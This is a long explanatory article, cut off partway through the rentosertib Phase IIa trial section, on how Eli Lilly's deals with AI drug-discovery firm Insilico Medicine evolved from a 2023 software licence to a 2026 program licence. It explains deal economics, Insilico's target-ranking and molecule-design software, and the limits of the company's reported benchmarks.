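# How the Eli Lilly–Insilico Medicine partnership grew from 2023 to 2026

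## The two companies and the kinds of deal they made

Eli Lilly is one of the world's largest drugmakers. Insilico Medicine is a much smaller company that uses artificial intelligence to find and design drugs. Their first deal was in 2023, when Lilly licensed Insilico's drug-design software. In November 2025 Lilly hired Insilico to discover new molecules, and in December 2025 it bought shares in Insilico's Hong Kong stock-market listing. In March 2026 Lilly took exclusive worldwide rights to a group of drugs that Insilico had designed but nobody had yet tested in people, and the two companies agreed on further research at the same time.

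Lilly bought something different in each deal. It first bought the use of a tool, then a piece of research, then a stake in Insilico, and finally rights to particular drugs. News coverage tends to treat these deals as one growing partnership. Fierce Biotech's *Lilly further embraces Insilico's AI tech* (2026), for instance, introduced the March 2026 deal as a way to grow Lilly's access to Insilico's AI engine, which is true of part of the deal.

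### Eli Lilly and Insilico Medicine

Colonel Eli Lilly founded his drug business in Indianapolis in 1876. At the end of 2025 the company had about 50,000 employees, including some 12,000 in research and development, and sold its products in about 90 countries, according to its *Form 10-K* for that year (the annual report that US-listed companies file with the securities regulator). Eli Lilly reported revenue of $65.2 billion for 2025, up 45% from 2024. Mounjaro, for type 2 diabetes, brought in $23.0 billion and Zepbound, chiefly for obesity, brought in $13.5 billion, which together made up 56% of the total.

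More than half of Lilly's revenue comes from one compound, tirzepatide, sold as Mounjaro and Zepbound, and the share is growing. Tirzepatide is a GLP-1 receptor agonist, a drug that activates the receptor for the gut hormone GLP-1, and it also acts on the receptor for a second gut hormone, GIP. Eli Lilly's *Lilly reports third-quarter 2026 financial results, raises full-year guidance* (2026) put revenue for that quarter at $24.4 billion, up 39%. The financial journalist 张雅琦 (Zhang Yaqi), in *礼来Q3营收同比增长39%大超预期*, put the two brands' share of that revenue at 66%. Lilly's newer weight-loss pill, Foundayo, contributed only $184 million.

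The main US patent on tirzepatide runs until 2036. Eli Lilly tells investors that the path from discovery to approval can take more than a decade, so a successor for 2036 has to be in the laboratory about now. Lilly can afford to fund many possible successors. It spent $4.2 billion on research and development in the third quarter of 2026, according to Zhang. At that rate, the $115 million due to Insilico at the start of the March 2026 deal is less than three days' spending.

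Alex Zhavoronkov founded Insilico in 2014. According to Fierce Biotech, he originally planned to use AI to predict how compounds would affect cells, as an alternative to animal testing. Reports disagree about where the company is based. Fierce Biotech places it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the March deal from there, while *Big Pharma Bets Big on AI* calls it a Hong Kong company. The parent is a Cayman Islands company with an office in the Hong Kong Science Park, and its shares have traded in Hong Kong since 30 December 2025, after an offering that raised $293 million. Insilico also does research in the United Arab Emirates, where it found the site's first drug candidate in April 2026.

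Insilico has two main businesses. One sells access to Pharma.AI, its suite of AI tools, which includes PandaOmics for ranking possible targets and Chemistry42 for designing small molecules. The other uses the same tools to develop drugs, either for partners or for Insilico itself, and brings in most of the revenue. Insilico Medicine's *Annual Report 2025* gives revenue of $48.8 million from drug discovery and development, and $4.9 million from software. The software business had 181 subscription customers, so it earned about $27,000 per customer.

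That larger income is also far less steady. It fell from $79.7 million in 2024, and much of the fall came from upfront payments on drugs licensed to others, which dropped from $58.0 million to $15.3 million. Insilico Medicine's *Interim Report 2026* (2026) shows that income from drug work then rose to $103.1 million in the first six months of 2026, out of total revenue of $106.3 million. By then Insilico had worked with 14 of the 20 largest drugmakers, but it still warned shareholders that it had "no guarantee or clear visibility on future revenue generation".

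### From target to human trials

A drug project starts with a target, which is a molecule in the body (usually a protein) that a drug acts on to treat a disease. Researchers need evidence that the target contributes to the disease and that a drug could bind to it. At this stage they have a hypothesis but do not yet have a compound.

Next they screen molecules against the target. Any molecule that shows measurable activity is a "hit", even if it is weak, it binds to a dozen other proteins, or the body destroys it within minutes. Chemists then make and test variants of the best hits, looking for greater potency (a smaller amount has the same effect), better selectivity (the molecule has less effect on other proteins) and better pharmacokinetics (how the body absorbs, distributes and clears it). The result is a "lead". Lead optimisation repeats the cycle with stricter requirements, including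 that the molecule has a safety margin and that a factory can make it. It ends when the company picks one molecule, the preclinical candidate ("PCC" in Insilico's documents), to go into the safety studies that regulators require before human trials.

The company chooses the preclinical candidate, and no regulator reviews the choice. Insilico Medicine measures its speed up to this point. By its own count, it had 33 preclinical candidates by the summer of 2026. It says it takes an average of 12 to 18 months to get from target discovery to candidate, compared with 4.5 years by traditional methods. That period ends before anyone knows whether the drug works in a patient.

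After safety studies in the laboratory and in animals, the developer asks a regulator for permission to begin human trials by filing an investigational new drug application, or IND. Each country's regulator decides separately. The US regulator cleared ISM8969, an Insilico drug that blocks an inflammation protein called NLRP3, for human trials in December 2025. The first volunteers took it in Australia in June 2026, and the Chinese regulator cleared it for trials that July.

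Human trials then come in three phases. In Phase I, a small group, often of healthy volunteers, takes the drug so that the developer can learn which doses people tolerate. Phase II tests the drug in patients and gives the first signs of whether it works. Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in many more patients, and regulators use the results to decide whether to approve it.

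Most candidates never get that far. Eli Lilly says the chance that any one discovery-stage molecule becomes a medicine is "extremely low", and that only a fraction of those entering early development reach the late stage. A preclinical candidate has passed the chemistry, but nearly all of the biological risk remains.

### Three kinds of contract

The contracts between Lilly and Insilico fall into three types, which differ in who does which work and who bears the loss when a drug fails. The table shows the usual pattern, though individual contracts depart from it.

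| | Software licence | Research collaboration | Program licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | The customer's own scientists | The supplier's scientists up to an agreed point, then the partner | The supplier before signing, the partner afterwards |
| Who chooses the target | The customer | Usually the partner | The supplier, before the partner arrives |
| Who owns the molecule | The customer | Usually the partner | The supplier keeps the patents; the partner holds the right to develop and sell |
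| Who bears the cost of failure | The customer | Both: the partner loses what it has paid, the supplier loses later payments | The supplier up to signing; after that the partner pays for the trials and the supplier loses later payments |
| How payment works | A subscription or licence fee | An upfront fee, milestones and often royalties | An upfront fee, milestones and usually royalties |

The simplest kind of deal is a software licence. Insilico either gives customers access to Pharma.AI by subscription or installs PandaOmics and Chemistry42 on their premises. Its fee does not depend on whether the customer finds a successful drug.

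In a research collaboration, the supplier delivers molecules. In a typical case, Insilico's project for the Chinese drugmaker Hisun had a preclinical candidate eight months after the two companies signed. The supplier has to pay chemists and outside laboratories for this work, which reduces its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs. Insilico reported that its gross margin fell from 90.4% in 2024 to 81.5% in 2025, mainly because discovery work for partners had become a larger part of the business. The company also describes collaborations in which it keeps no intellectual property. If a drug from one of those succeeds, Insilico receives only what the contract promised.

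A program is a project to develop a drug against one target, whatever stage it has reached. With a program licence, the partner gets an existing program, so it can look at the laboratory data before it pays and skip the years of work behind them. Until then, the supplier carries the risk, including the cost of programs that no one wants to license. Insilico records the cost of inventing a drug under research and development, which totalled $81.4 million in 2025, and does not count it against the later licence income, so its accounts make this business look cheaper than it is.

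Program licences also differ in how much of the rights to a drug they transfer. The Taiwanese company TaiGen holds rights to ISM4808, an Insilico anaemia drug, only in Greater China, and Insilico keeps the rights in the rest of the world. Insilico and its partner Hygtia each hold half of the global rights to ISM8969. Lilly's licence of March 2026 is exclusive and worldwide, so Insilico cannot sell the same rights to another company. The agreement also includes a research collaboration on targets that Lilly selects, so it combines two of the three deal types.

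The share purchase of December 2025 was a different kind of deal. Lilly was a cornerstone investor, one that commits before a Hong Kong listing to buy a fixed amount of stock at the offer price. The shares give Lilly no claim on any particular molecule. Their value depends on the whole company, including the drugs Insilico makes for Lilly's competitors.

### Upfront payments, milestones, royalties and headline value

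Announcements of drug deals nearly always lead with the largest number available, and an invented example shows how little that number may mean. Suppose a drugmaker licenses one program from a small biotechnology company. It owes $10 million upfront on signing, whatever happens to the drug later. It also agrees to four milestone payments, each due only if a stated event occurs, and a royalty of 5% of sales. The chances in the table are also invented.

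| Event | Payment | Chance that it happens | Payment × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing | $10m | 100% | $10m |
| First patient in Phase I | $5m | 60% | $3m |
| Start of Phase III | $15m | 20% | $3m |
| First approval | $70m | 10% | $7m |
| Yearly sales pass $1bn | $200m | 2% | $4m |
| Total | $300m | | $27m |

The headline value of this deal, the figure in the press release, is $300 million. That is the total of the upfront and milestone payments if every milestone is met. On these odds, the biotechnology company should expect about $27 million, or 9% of the headline value, before royalties. If the drug fails in Phase II, the company keeps $15 million and gets no more. If regulators approve the drug and it sells $400 million a year, the company collects $100 million in upfront and milestone payments, plus $20 million a year in royalties, but never receives the last and largest milestone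 payment.

Royalties normally sit outside a deal's headline value because future sales have no upper limit. They are often "tiered", meaning that the percentage changes as sales pass set levels. Companies do not always count royalties the same way, so the headline values of the November 2025 and March 2026 deals are not quite comparable. For the March 2026 deal, Bloomberg's *Lilly, Insilico Ink Deal on AI Drugs Worth Up to $2.75 Billion* (2026) lists royalties on top of the total. For the November 2025 deal, Pharmaceutical Executive's *Eli Lilly and Insilico Enter $2.75 Billion Research and Licensing Agreement* (2026) and Insilico's annual report both include them in the figure of "over $100 million".

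Two of Insilico's other contracts from 2026 show that a deal with a much larger headline value can bring in less money early on. Insilico could receive more than $2.5 billion from the Korean company SK Biopharmaceuticals, but at most $18 million of that comes upfront or from early milestones. Its contract with the Japanese drugmaker Takeda has a headline value of about $600 million, including about $60 million in starting fees, near-term payments and milestones.

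Insilico Medicine puts the combined value of its significant agreements since 2021 at about $11 billion. Roughly $7.3 billion of that comes from deals announced in 2026, which have had little time to pay out. The older deals account for the other $3.7 billion or so, but Insilico's entire revenue from 2022 to 2025, including software, was $223 million, or about 6% of that sum. Some drugs from the older deals are still in trials and may yet earn more.

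Outsiders cannot make the same calculation, even roughly, for Lilly's largest deal with Insilico. As BioSpace pointed out in *Lilly Doubles Down on Insilico's AI Medicines, Bets up to $2.75B*, the companies did not break down the milestones behind the $2.75 billion, so outsiders can't tell how much depends on early laboratory work and how much on blockbuster sales.

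## 2023: Lilly licenses Insilico's drug-design software

The main source on Lilly's 2023 software licence is *Insilico and Lilly enter a research and licensing collaboration* (2025), Insilico Medicine's press release about a later deal. In it, Insilico traces the partnership back to an "AI-based software licensing agreement" in 2023, and Alex Zhavoronkov calls Lilly "a valued user of our Pharma.AI software suite". Neither company has published the licence contract, its price, its duration or the tools it covers.

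Later accounts add few details about the 2023 licence. Lilly wanted the tools for its own discovery work, according to Labmate Online's *Insilico Medicine announces alliance with Eli Lilly to apply generative AI*. In an interview for *Insilico and Eli Lilly Announce a Major Collaboration*, Zhavoronkov said that the relationship had "evolved from tools to collaboration to assets", where "tools" refers to the 2023 licence.

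Insilico Medicine's *Application Proof*, the draft prospectus it filed in Hong Kong in May 2025, lists Lilly as a user of Generative Chemistry, the part of Chemistry42 that designs new small molecules. It lists other companies as users of PandaOmics, including Novo Nordisk, Teva and Johnson & Johnson's research arm, Janssen. Both lists end with "and others", so Lilly may have used PandaOmics too, but molecule design is the only specific use by Lilly that Insilico has confirmed.

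### A possible clue to the price

The draft prospectus may also give the price of Lilly's license. It lists Insilico Medicine's five largest customers for each year, some of them anonymously. The fourth largest in 2023 was "Customer A", an American drugmaker with a market value of $734.61 billion, which brought in $1.0 million for an "AI based software license". The later press release uses almost the same wording. Lilly is also the world's most valuable drugmaker, according to *Big Pharma Bets Big on AI*, and no other American drugmaker was worth close to that much in the spring of 2025.

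The dates fit less well, because Customer A probably started in 2022 or earlier, before the date Insilico gives for its partnership with Lilly. By the end of 2023, Insilico counted two years of dealings with Customer A but only one with the cancer-drug company Exelixis, which had signed in September 2023. A trial period before the main contract would explain the gap, but Insilico has never identified Customer A, so matching it to Lilly remains a guess.

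If the guess is right and Customer A was Lilly, the company was an unusually large software customer. Insilico earned $3.4 million from software in 2023 and had 50 subscribers. Customer A accounted for 30% of that revenue, and the other 49 paid an average of about $48,000 each.

Customer A dropped out of Insilico's top five customers in 2024. The fifth-largest brought in $651,000 that year, so revenue from Customer A fell by at least a third. Accounting could explain some of the fall. When Insilico installs software on a customer's own system, it records the whole fee once the customer accepts the installation, so a licence lasting several years would count entirely in the first year.

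### What a software licence includes

Customers use Insilico's hosted software through a web browser, and the calculations run on a cloud service that Insilico manages. Installed software runs on computers or a private cloud that the customer controls. A drugmaker may well prefer an installed copy because it never has to send a supplier the structures of its unpatented molecules, which are valuable secrets. Insilico has not said which arrangement Lilly chose. In 2025, Insilico earned $3.8 million from hosted access and $1.1 million from installed software, with the latter nearly double the $0.6 million earned in 2024.

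Under the usual terms Insilico Medicine describes, a subscription lasts a year and the customer signs a new agreement or order to renew it. The price is fixed and non-refundable, and payment is due within 30 days of the invoice. Either side can end the contract if the other commits a serious breach or becomes insolvent. Insilico keeps all rights in the software. The company still named Lilly as a user in May 2025, so if Lilly was on these terms, it had probably renewed at least once.

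The fixed fee helps explain why Insilico has put far more effort into research collaborations and program licences, where it can share in a drug's success.

A software licence also leaves out most of what Insilico has. It does not include the company's scientists, who numbered more than 241 in spring 2025 and made up about 78% of its full-time staff, or the more than 40 outside contractors that make and test molecules for Insilico. It also excludes the company's automated laboratory in Suzhou, China, which opened in December 2022 with robots that grow cells, handle liquids and read genetic sequences. The customer gets no rights to any drug Insilico has designed for itself.

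These omissions matter because Insilico argues that its main advantage is Pharma.AI's "full integration with our biology teams", whose laboratory results are used to improve the models. A customer gets models that have already benefited from this, but has to supply its own chemists, biologists and experiments from then on. This was less of a drawback for Lilly, which already had all three, than it would be for a small company.

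### How PandaOmics ranks targets

PandaOmics, which Insilico has developed since 2014, helps choose which of the body's roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes a new drug project should target. It uses both "omics" data and text as evidence.

Omics data are measurements of a whole class of molecules at once, such as the activity of every gene in a tissue sample. For a lung disease, researchers would compare samples from patients with samples from healthy people and look for genes that are more or less active in the patients. This comparison alone gives a poor list of targets because thousands of genes behave differently in a damaged organ, and most of these changes result from the disease rather than cause it.

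The software therefore also analyses pathways, groups of genes that act together to carry out a process. If several pathways that produce scar tissue are overactive, a protein that influences all of them is a more promising target than a protein at the end of one. Insilico says it chose TNIK as the target of rentosertib, its drug for lung scarring, because TNIK helps regulate at least three signalling pathways involved in scarring.

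The text evidence comes from scientific papers, clinical trial records and grant applications. Language models extract statements that connect a target with a disease and store them in a knowledge graph, a network in which each link records one such connection. A target with many links has a lot of published support.

More than 20 models turn all this into scores, which PandaOmics combines into a ranked list. The two kinds of evidence often favour different proteins, so the user has to decide what kind of target to look for. A protein with hundreds of papers behind it is a safer choice, but competitors know about it too. One that stands out only in the omics data may be a real discovery or noise. In one project, an unnamed global drugmaker asked Insilico for proteins that had never been in a clinical study, could be reached by a small molecule or antibody, carried a limited risk of toxicity,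 and took part in a particular biological process. Requirements like these exclude most of the list before anyone looks at the ranking.

In March 2023 Insilico Medicine added ChatPandaGPT, which uses a model from OpenAI's ChatGPT to translate a user's plain-language question into a database query and the result back into prose. Insilico leaves it out of the version it offers in China. In the autumn of 2025 the company made a larger change, revising the data and the ranking and adding four scores produced by a language model. They rate a target for confidence, commercial tractability, druggability and clarity of mechanism. Commercial tractability and druggability concern whether a company could make and sell a drug against the target, so a protein that has nothing to do with the disease can still score well on both.

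### What TargetPro's 71.6% measures

In 2025 Insilico launched TargetPro, a set of target-finding models, each trained for a particular disease. Insilico reports that TargetPro retrieved 71.6% of known clinical targets, two to three times as many as public tools such as Open Targets, a free database that links genes to diseases.

A known clinical target is a protein for which a drug has already entered human trials. The test counts how many of these proteins the model lists for the disease. A high score shows that the software can use biological data to identify many of the proteins that experienced researchers chose. This is a sensible minimum requirement, because a tool that failed it would be hard to trust on anything else.

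The figure is more impressive if the model's list is short. Suppose a disease has 50 known clinical targets and the model finds 36 of them, or 72%. If it lists 100 proteins, more than a third are ones that companies have thought worth testing, while 100 proteins drawn at random from 20,000 would probably include none. If it lists 2,000, a random draw of the same size would include about five, and researchers would have nearly 2,000 other suggestions to sort through. Insilico's annual report gives the percentage but not the length of the list. The comparison with Open Targets is more informative, provided that both tools' lists were the same length.

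A more basic limit is that companies have already tested drugs against all of these targets. Most such drugs fail, often because the target doesn't matter enough in patients, yet the test still gives full credit for finding a target that failed. A correct target that nobody has tried earns no credit, even though it is the kind a customer would most like to find.

The model's data may also have contained clues to some of the correct answers. Researchers publish many more papers about a protein once it becomes a clinical target, so a model that uses papers as data can identify such targets by how much has been written about them. The best check is to train the model only on data from before a certain date and test whether it identifies targets that entered trials afterwards. The annual report does not mention whether Insilico did this for TargetPro.

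Insilico did use a test of this kind for another tool, inClinico, which it began selling in November 2022. inClinico estimates the chance that a drug in Phase II will advance to Phase III, using information about the target, the molecule, the trial's design and who can enroll. Insilico trained it on trial results from before 2021 and tested it on results reported between January and September 2021. It scored 0.86 on a measure called AUC, on which guessing would score 0.5. A score of 0.86 means that, given one trial that succeeded and one that failed, the tool rates the successful one higher 86% of the time.

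A smaller test was less conclusive. In 2019 a large drugmaker asked Insilico to predict seven outcomes from six of the drugmaker's Phase II trials, and inClinico got five right. Tossing a coin would get five or more right about 23% of the time.

Insilico also reports that 95.7% of the new targets TargetPro proposed had an available protein structure, 86.5% were druggable and 46% had potential for repurposing. A known structure lets chemists start designing at once. Repurposing usually means that a drug against the same protein already exists for another disease, so nearly half of the new targets may be new only for the disease in question. These figures describe how practical the targets are, but they don't show that blocking the proteins would help patients.

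### How Chemistry42 designs molecules

Chemistry42, which Insilico Medicine launched in 2020, is the tool Lilly is known to have used. Researchers who know the target's three-dimensional shape can give the software the pocket in the protein where a drug would sit. Otherwise, they can supply a molecule already known to bind to the target (a ligand), and the software searches for others with the same important features.

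The software then alternates between a generative module, which proposes molecules, and a reward module, which scores them. Chemists can also use the reward module on its own to score molecules that people have drawn.

Chemistry42 contains more than 40 models, which Insilico selected from over 300 that it had built and tested. Some are autoencoders, which learn to compress a molecule into a short list of numbers and then rebuild it from those numbers. After enough training, similar lists produce similar molecules, so the software can create a new molecule by slightly changing a known molecule's numbers. Others are generative adversarial networks, which Insilico first published on in 2016. In these, one model generates molecules while another learns to distinguish them from real ones, and both improve until the generated molecules look chemically plausible.

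Plausible chemistry is easy to generate in huge quantities, and nearly all of it is useless as medicine. Most of the work therefore lies in the scoring. Several applications in Chemistry42 each deal with a different problem:

| Application | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Generative Chemistry | Which new molecules might fit the target, and how well |
| ADMET Profiling | How the body would absorb, distribute, break down and excrete the molecule, and whether it might be toxic |
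| Golden Cubes | Which unintended kinases (a large family of similar enzymes) the molecule would also affect |
| Alchemistry | How much more tightly one molecule binds than a close relative |
| Retrosynthesis | Which chemical steps would produce the molecule |
| Model Training | New predictions fitted to the customer's own data |
| MolSpace | How the generated molecules compare with publicly known ones |

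The scores go back to the generative module, which then produces more molecules like those that scored well. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which outputs earn a reward. Because the module is optimised for high scores, which don't guarantee good drugs, it will soon put a chemical feature in nearly every molecule if a scoring model wrongly favours that feature. Trained chemists therefore review the structures, and only laboratory tests can settle whether the scores were right.

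Novelty has to be checked separately, because a molecule that resembles a competitor's drug may score very well and still be impossible to patent. Insilico argues that its generators tend to produce new structures instead of close copies of existing drugs, and that new structures have more room to improve on those drugs. New structures are also riskier, since chemists know less about how they will behave.

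### One molecule through the loop

For example, a team might want a pill that blocks a kinase involved in inflammation. The researchers would load the protein's structure into Chemistry42, mark the pocket, and require every design to bond to one particular point inside it. They would also limit the molecule's size, because large molecules are harder for the gut to absorb.

Among thousands of designs is molecule A, which fits the pocket very well. The scoring models rate it from 0 to 1 on binding, on stability in the liver and on selectivity, and in this example the software multiplies the three numbers together. (Real systems combine more scores and may do it differently.)

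| Version | Change | Binding | Stability | Selectivity | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | First design | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| B | A greasy ring gives way to one that contains nitrogen | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| C | A small side group is added | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.43 |

Molecule A has the best binding of the three but the worst total score. Greasy molecules often bind strongly, but the liver tends to break them down quickly, and a drug that disappears within minutes is no use however well it binds. B binds less strongly but is more stable. C has a side group that fits in the target's pocket but collides with the walls of similar pockets in other kinases, which makes it more selective.

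The chemists then use Retrosynthesis to generate a six-step route for making C. They know from experience that one step gives a poor yield, so they find an alternative. They use Alchemistry to compare C with 40 closely related molecules, and pick 12 molecules to make.

A few weeks later the laboratory results arrive. C is as stable as the software predicted but binds ten times more weakly than predicted. D, a related molecule with a lower score, binds well. The team enters all 12 results into Model Training, which adjusts the predictions for this family of molecules. The software now gives C's side group less weight, and the next designs look more like D. The researchers repeat the cycle until one molecule meets every requirement for a preclinical candidate or they give up on the target.

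The software saves effort mainly by reducing how many molecules people have to make. In its own programs, Insilico Medicine makes and tests 60 to 200 molecules for each candidate. A customer's count will also depend on how good its chemists and experiments are.

### What Insilico has added since 2023

Insilico described both main tools in the *Journal of Chemical Information and Modeling*, in papers it lists as *PandaOmics* and *Chemistry42*. The software still follows the basic design in those papers, which is to rank the targets, generate molecules, score them and repeat. But several of the parts have changed a good deal since Lilly signed its licence.

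One of them is Alchemistry, which estimates binding from physics instead of from patterns in past data. Calculating how tightly a single molecule binds is very difficult, so Alchemistry calculates the difference between two similar ones. The computer gradually turns molecule A into molecule B, once inside the protein's pocket and once in water, and works out the energy that each change takes. Subtracting one from the other gives the difference in binding:

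ΔΔG = ΔG (A to B in the pocket) − ΔG (A to B in water)

If the result is negative, B binds more tightly. At room temperature, a difference of 1.4 kilocalories per mole means binding about ten times as tight. An error of 1 kilocalorie per mole, which is common even for good methods, therefore makes the estimated binding strength wrong by a factor of five.

Alchemistry 2.0, released in 2025, first simulates the normal motion of the atoms with each molecule in place, then runs many rapid switches between the two molecules from different starting points. The switches are independent, so many processors can run them at once. Insilico Medicine says the new version is two to four times as fast as earlier ones, with "industry-level accuracy", but it gives no error figure in its annual report. The added speed lets chemists compare more molecules before choosing which to make.

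In 2025, Insilico also updated Chemistry42's Generative Chemistry so that it can take requirements, such as a point where the molecule must form a bond, directly from the shape of the protein. The same year, Insilico rebuilt the ADMET models and added MDFlow, which simulates how a protein and a molecule move together.

A bigger change is Nach01, a single model that handles many tasks that used to need separate models. It works with chemical structures, proteins and scientific text, so a user can describe a molecule in words and ask for its structure, or give a structure and ask for a description. It has 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and was trained on more than 80 billion tokens (small pieces of text and chemical notation). Nach01 is far smaller than the general-purpose models of 2026, which makes it cheap for customers to retrain on their own data. Customers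 have been able to get it through Amazon's cloud marketplace since 2025.

The evidence for Nach01 in the draft prospectus comes from Insilico's own tests. Insilico reports that after extra training on chemical reactions, Nach01 predicted a correct route for making 95% of molecules. After extra training on ADMET data, it beat the company's previous best models on 65% of the properties tested, and by more than 10% on a quarter of them. The older models were as good or better on the rest, so a customer would have reason to keep both. Insilico does not describe the test molecules in the prospectus, which matters for the 95% figure because routes to familiar kinds of molecule are much easier to plan than routes to new ones.

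Insilico has also extended the software beyond small-molecule design. In July 2024 it introduced Generative Biologics, which designs proteins such as antibodies. Lilly's 2023 licence could not have covered that tool at the start. DORA, a writing assistant, uses several AI agents to search the literature and draft scientific documents, and a 2025 upgrade let it connect with more outside AI tools. Another assistant, Copilot, takes plain-language instructions and runs the relevant part of Pharma.AI, for instance to look for targets or generate molecules.

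In January 2026 Insilico Medicine introduced Science MMAI Gym, which trains other developers' general-purpose models to do drug-discovery tasks. The company advertises improvements of up to ten times on some benchmarks, though a model that starts with a very low score can improve tenfold and still be poor. Insilico's first partner on the product was Liquid AI, and the two companies produced small scientific models for drug discovery. The product reflects a change in the market since 2023, when drugmakers that wanted AI for chemistry had to look mostly for specialised software.

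### A small business with many customers

Lilly was one of many companies with access to these tools. The figures below come from the draft prospectus and the 2025 annual report, except for the last column, which is software revenue divided by the number of subscribers.

| Year | Software revenue | Share of all revenue | Subscribers | Revenue per subscriber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $1.5m | 5.0% | 41 | $37,000 |
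| 2023 | $3.4m | 6.6% | 50 | $67,000 |
| 2024 | $4.0m | 4.6% | 153 | $26,000 |
| 2025 | $4.9m | 8.7% | 181 | $27,000 |

Insilico's software revenue more than tripled in three years, but in 2025 it was still less than 5% of the $115 million that Lilly agreed to pay upfront in March 2026. The number of subscribers tripled in 2024 while revenue rose by only 18%, so the new customers must have paid much less than the old ones. Sales of a cheaper product such as DORA could explain this, though Insilico does not report revenue by product.

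By its own count, Insilico was working with 13 of the 20 largest drugmakers by the end of 2025. That total includes research collaborations and other deals, so the number with a software licence may be lower, but Lilly, Novo Nordisk and Johnson & Johnson are all named as software users. Several of Lilly's main competitors could therefore use some of the same tools, so any advantage Lilly gained from the licence had to come from how its own scientists used them.

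Besides Lilly, Insilico Medicine names three users of Generative Chemistry: the Chinese drugmaker Fosun, the investment firm Deerfield and the American company Blueprint Medicines. The customer list is fairly weak evidence for Insilico's technology, though the company presents it to investors as "external validation". A subscription at these prices costs a large drugmaker less than one chemist's salary, and a company can easily try several such tools at once to see which are good. Fosun and Deerfield were also investors in Insilico, which gave them another reason to use its products.

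Renewals would be better evidence, because by then the customer has seen the results. Insilico calls its retention rate high, but attributes it partly to "elevating switching costs", because scientists get used to the software and moving to another supplier takes effort. Some customers may stay only because switching is hard.

Insilico also uses the software to meet customers for larger deals. The company told investors in the draft prospectus that it expected to deepen existing relationships and seek "higher economic value opportunities". By then, Lilly's scientists had been able to try Chemistry42 on their own problems for about two years, at little cost and with no obligation to buy anything else.

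## 2023 to 2025: what Insilico's own drugs had shown

When Lilly licensed Insilico's software in 2023, none of Insilico's drugs had completed a placebo-controlled trial in patients. By November 2025, when the two companies signed their second agreement, one had, and other drugmakers had bought the rights to several more. Neither company has published Lilly's reasons for the later deals, so outsiders can't tell how much these results mattered to Lilly.

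### How quickly Insilico reaches a candidate

Insilico takes an average of 12 to 18 months to reach a preclinical candidate, compared with the 4.5 years it gives for traditional methods. A footnote in its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) defines a candidate in some detail but cites no source for the 4.5 years.

In a press release seven weeks before the interim results, Insilico Medicine (2026) also used a lower figure for traditional early discovery, 2.5 to 4 years. *AI Meets IPF*, a 2025 article by Insilico researchers, gives the same range, and an average of 13 months for Insilico. A review of the field, *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, uses 3 to 5 years. An 18-month project saves one year compared with a conventional 2.5 years, and three years compared with 4.5. The 4.5-year figure may include the search for a target and the lower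 one may leave it out, but Insilico compares both with the same 12 to 18 months.

Insilico picks the projects, and its average covers only those that produced a candidate. Other companies are already working on most of its targets. On an investor call in August 2026, transcribed by Insilico Medicine (2026), Zhavoronkov said that six of the company's targets were "first-in-class", meaning that nobody else was pursuing them for the same disease, and the other 27 were "best-in-class", meaning that Insilico aims to improve on rival drugs. The list includes the GLP-1 receptor and the cancer protein KRAS, which other researchers had linked to disease long before. Zhavoronkov said the mix was deliberate, because large drugmakers tend to avoid unproven targets until a drug has worked in Phase II.

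Insilico seems to take longer to choose a drug candidate when the target is new. It took 18 months, the top of its range, for TNIK, the target of the lung drug rentosertib. It probably took longer for "Target Z", an undisclosed target for pain. Insilico's researchers spent eight months confirming that Target Z mattered, partly by breeding mice without the gene. A key result came almost two years before the August 2026 call, but they didn't choose a candidate until July 2026.

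Insilico's count of 60 to 200 molecules per program is easier to establish because it doesn't depend on an estimate of how other companies work. ISM0676, an obesity drug that blocks the GIP receptor, took fewer than 200 molecules and 14 months from the start of the project.

Insilico has a better argument for the quality of its candidates than for its speed. Zhavoronkov told investors that none had yet failed in the safety studies required before human trials. He had expected about 30% to fail, based on a 2010 paper by Steven Paul. Thirteen candidates have permission for human trials. If each had faced a 30% risk of failure, the chance of all 13 passing would be about 1%, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

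Insilico's definition of a candidate may partly explain its record. The company usually runs 28-day studies in at least two animal species before it names a candidate, so some molecules that would fail as candidates elsewhere are never counted. At least 11 candidates named before 2026 also had no permission for trials by August 2026. Some may still be waiting, but a company can shelve a drug without recording a failure.

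### How Insilico found TNIK and designed rentosertib

Insilico's case depends mainly on rentosertib (earlier called ISM001-055 or INS018_055), a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF). In IPF, scar tissue builds up in the lungs for no known reason, and patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis. The two standard drugs, nintedanib and pirfenidone, slow the loss of lung function but don't reverse it.

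In 2019 Insilico's researchers used PandaOmics to look for a new target in data on lung fibrosis. According to *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story*, they trained the model on data up to a fixed date to predict later targets. They then applied filters, including one that favoured new proteins that a small molecule could block. The software also scored proteins for their links to ageing. TNIK came first in a search that covered only kinases and their relatives, so the result depended on people's choices as well as the model's ranking.

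TNIK was a new target for fibrosis, but cancer researchers had studied it for years because it helps switch on genes that make cells multiply. It is involved in several scarring pathways, so a single drug that blocks it might have a broad effect against fibrosis. But a protein with many roles in the body is harder to block safely, which is a reason to watch for side effects.

Chemistry42 then designed molecules to fit the enzyme. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, the software worked from the structure of TNIK's hinge, the strip that joins the two halves of a kinase. It generated molecules that could form a hydrogen bond with a specific point on the hinge and had a greasy section that filled a deep pocket in the protein. Insilico's chemists made and tested the designs, and the company chose its candidate in February 2021.

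A widely repeated figure for the out-of-pocket cost of reaching that point is about $150,000. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* advises caution with both the cost and the 18 months because they come from the industry itself. Such a small sum presumably excludes salaries and the years of spending on the software.

The drug reduced scarring in animal models of lung, kidney and skin disease. Healthy volunteers then tolerated it well in two Phase I trials, one with 78 people and a second in China. Insilico's scientists published this work in *Nature Biotechnology* in March 2024 as *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*.

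### The Phase IIa trial

The first trial in patients ran in China from 2023 to August 2024. Doctors at 22 sites randomly assigned 71 people with IPF to four groups for 12 weeks. Seventeen took a placebo, and three groups of 18 took rentosertib at 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking what. Patients could stay on nintedanib or pirfenidone, and about half did.

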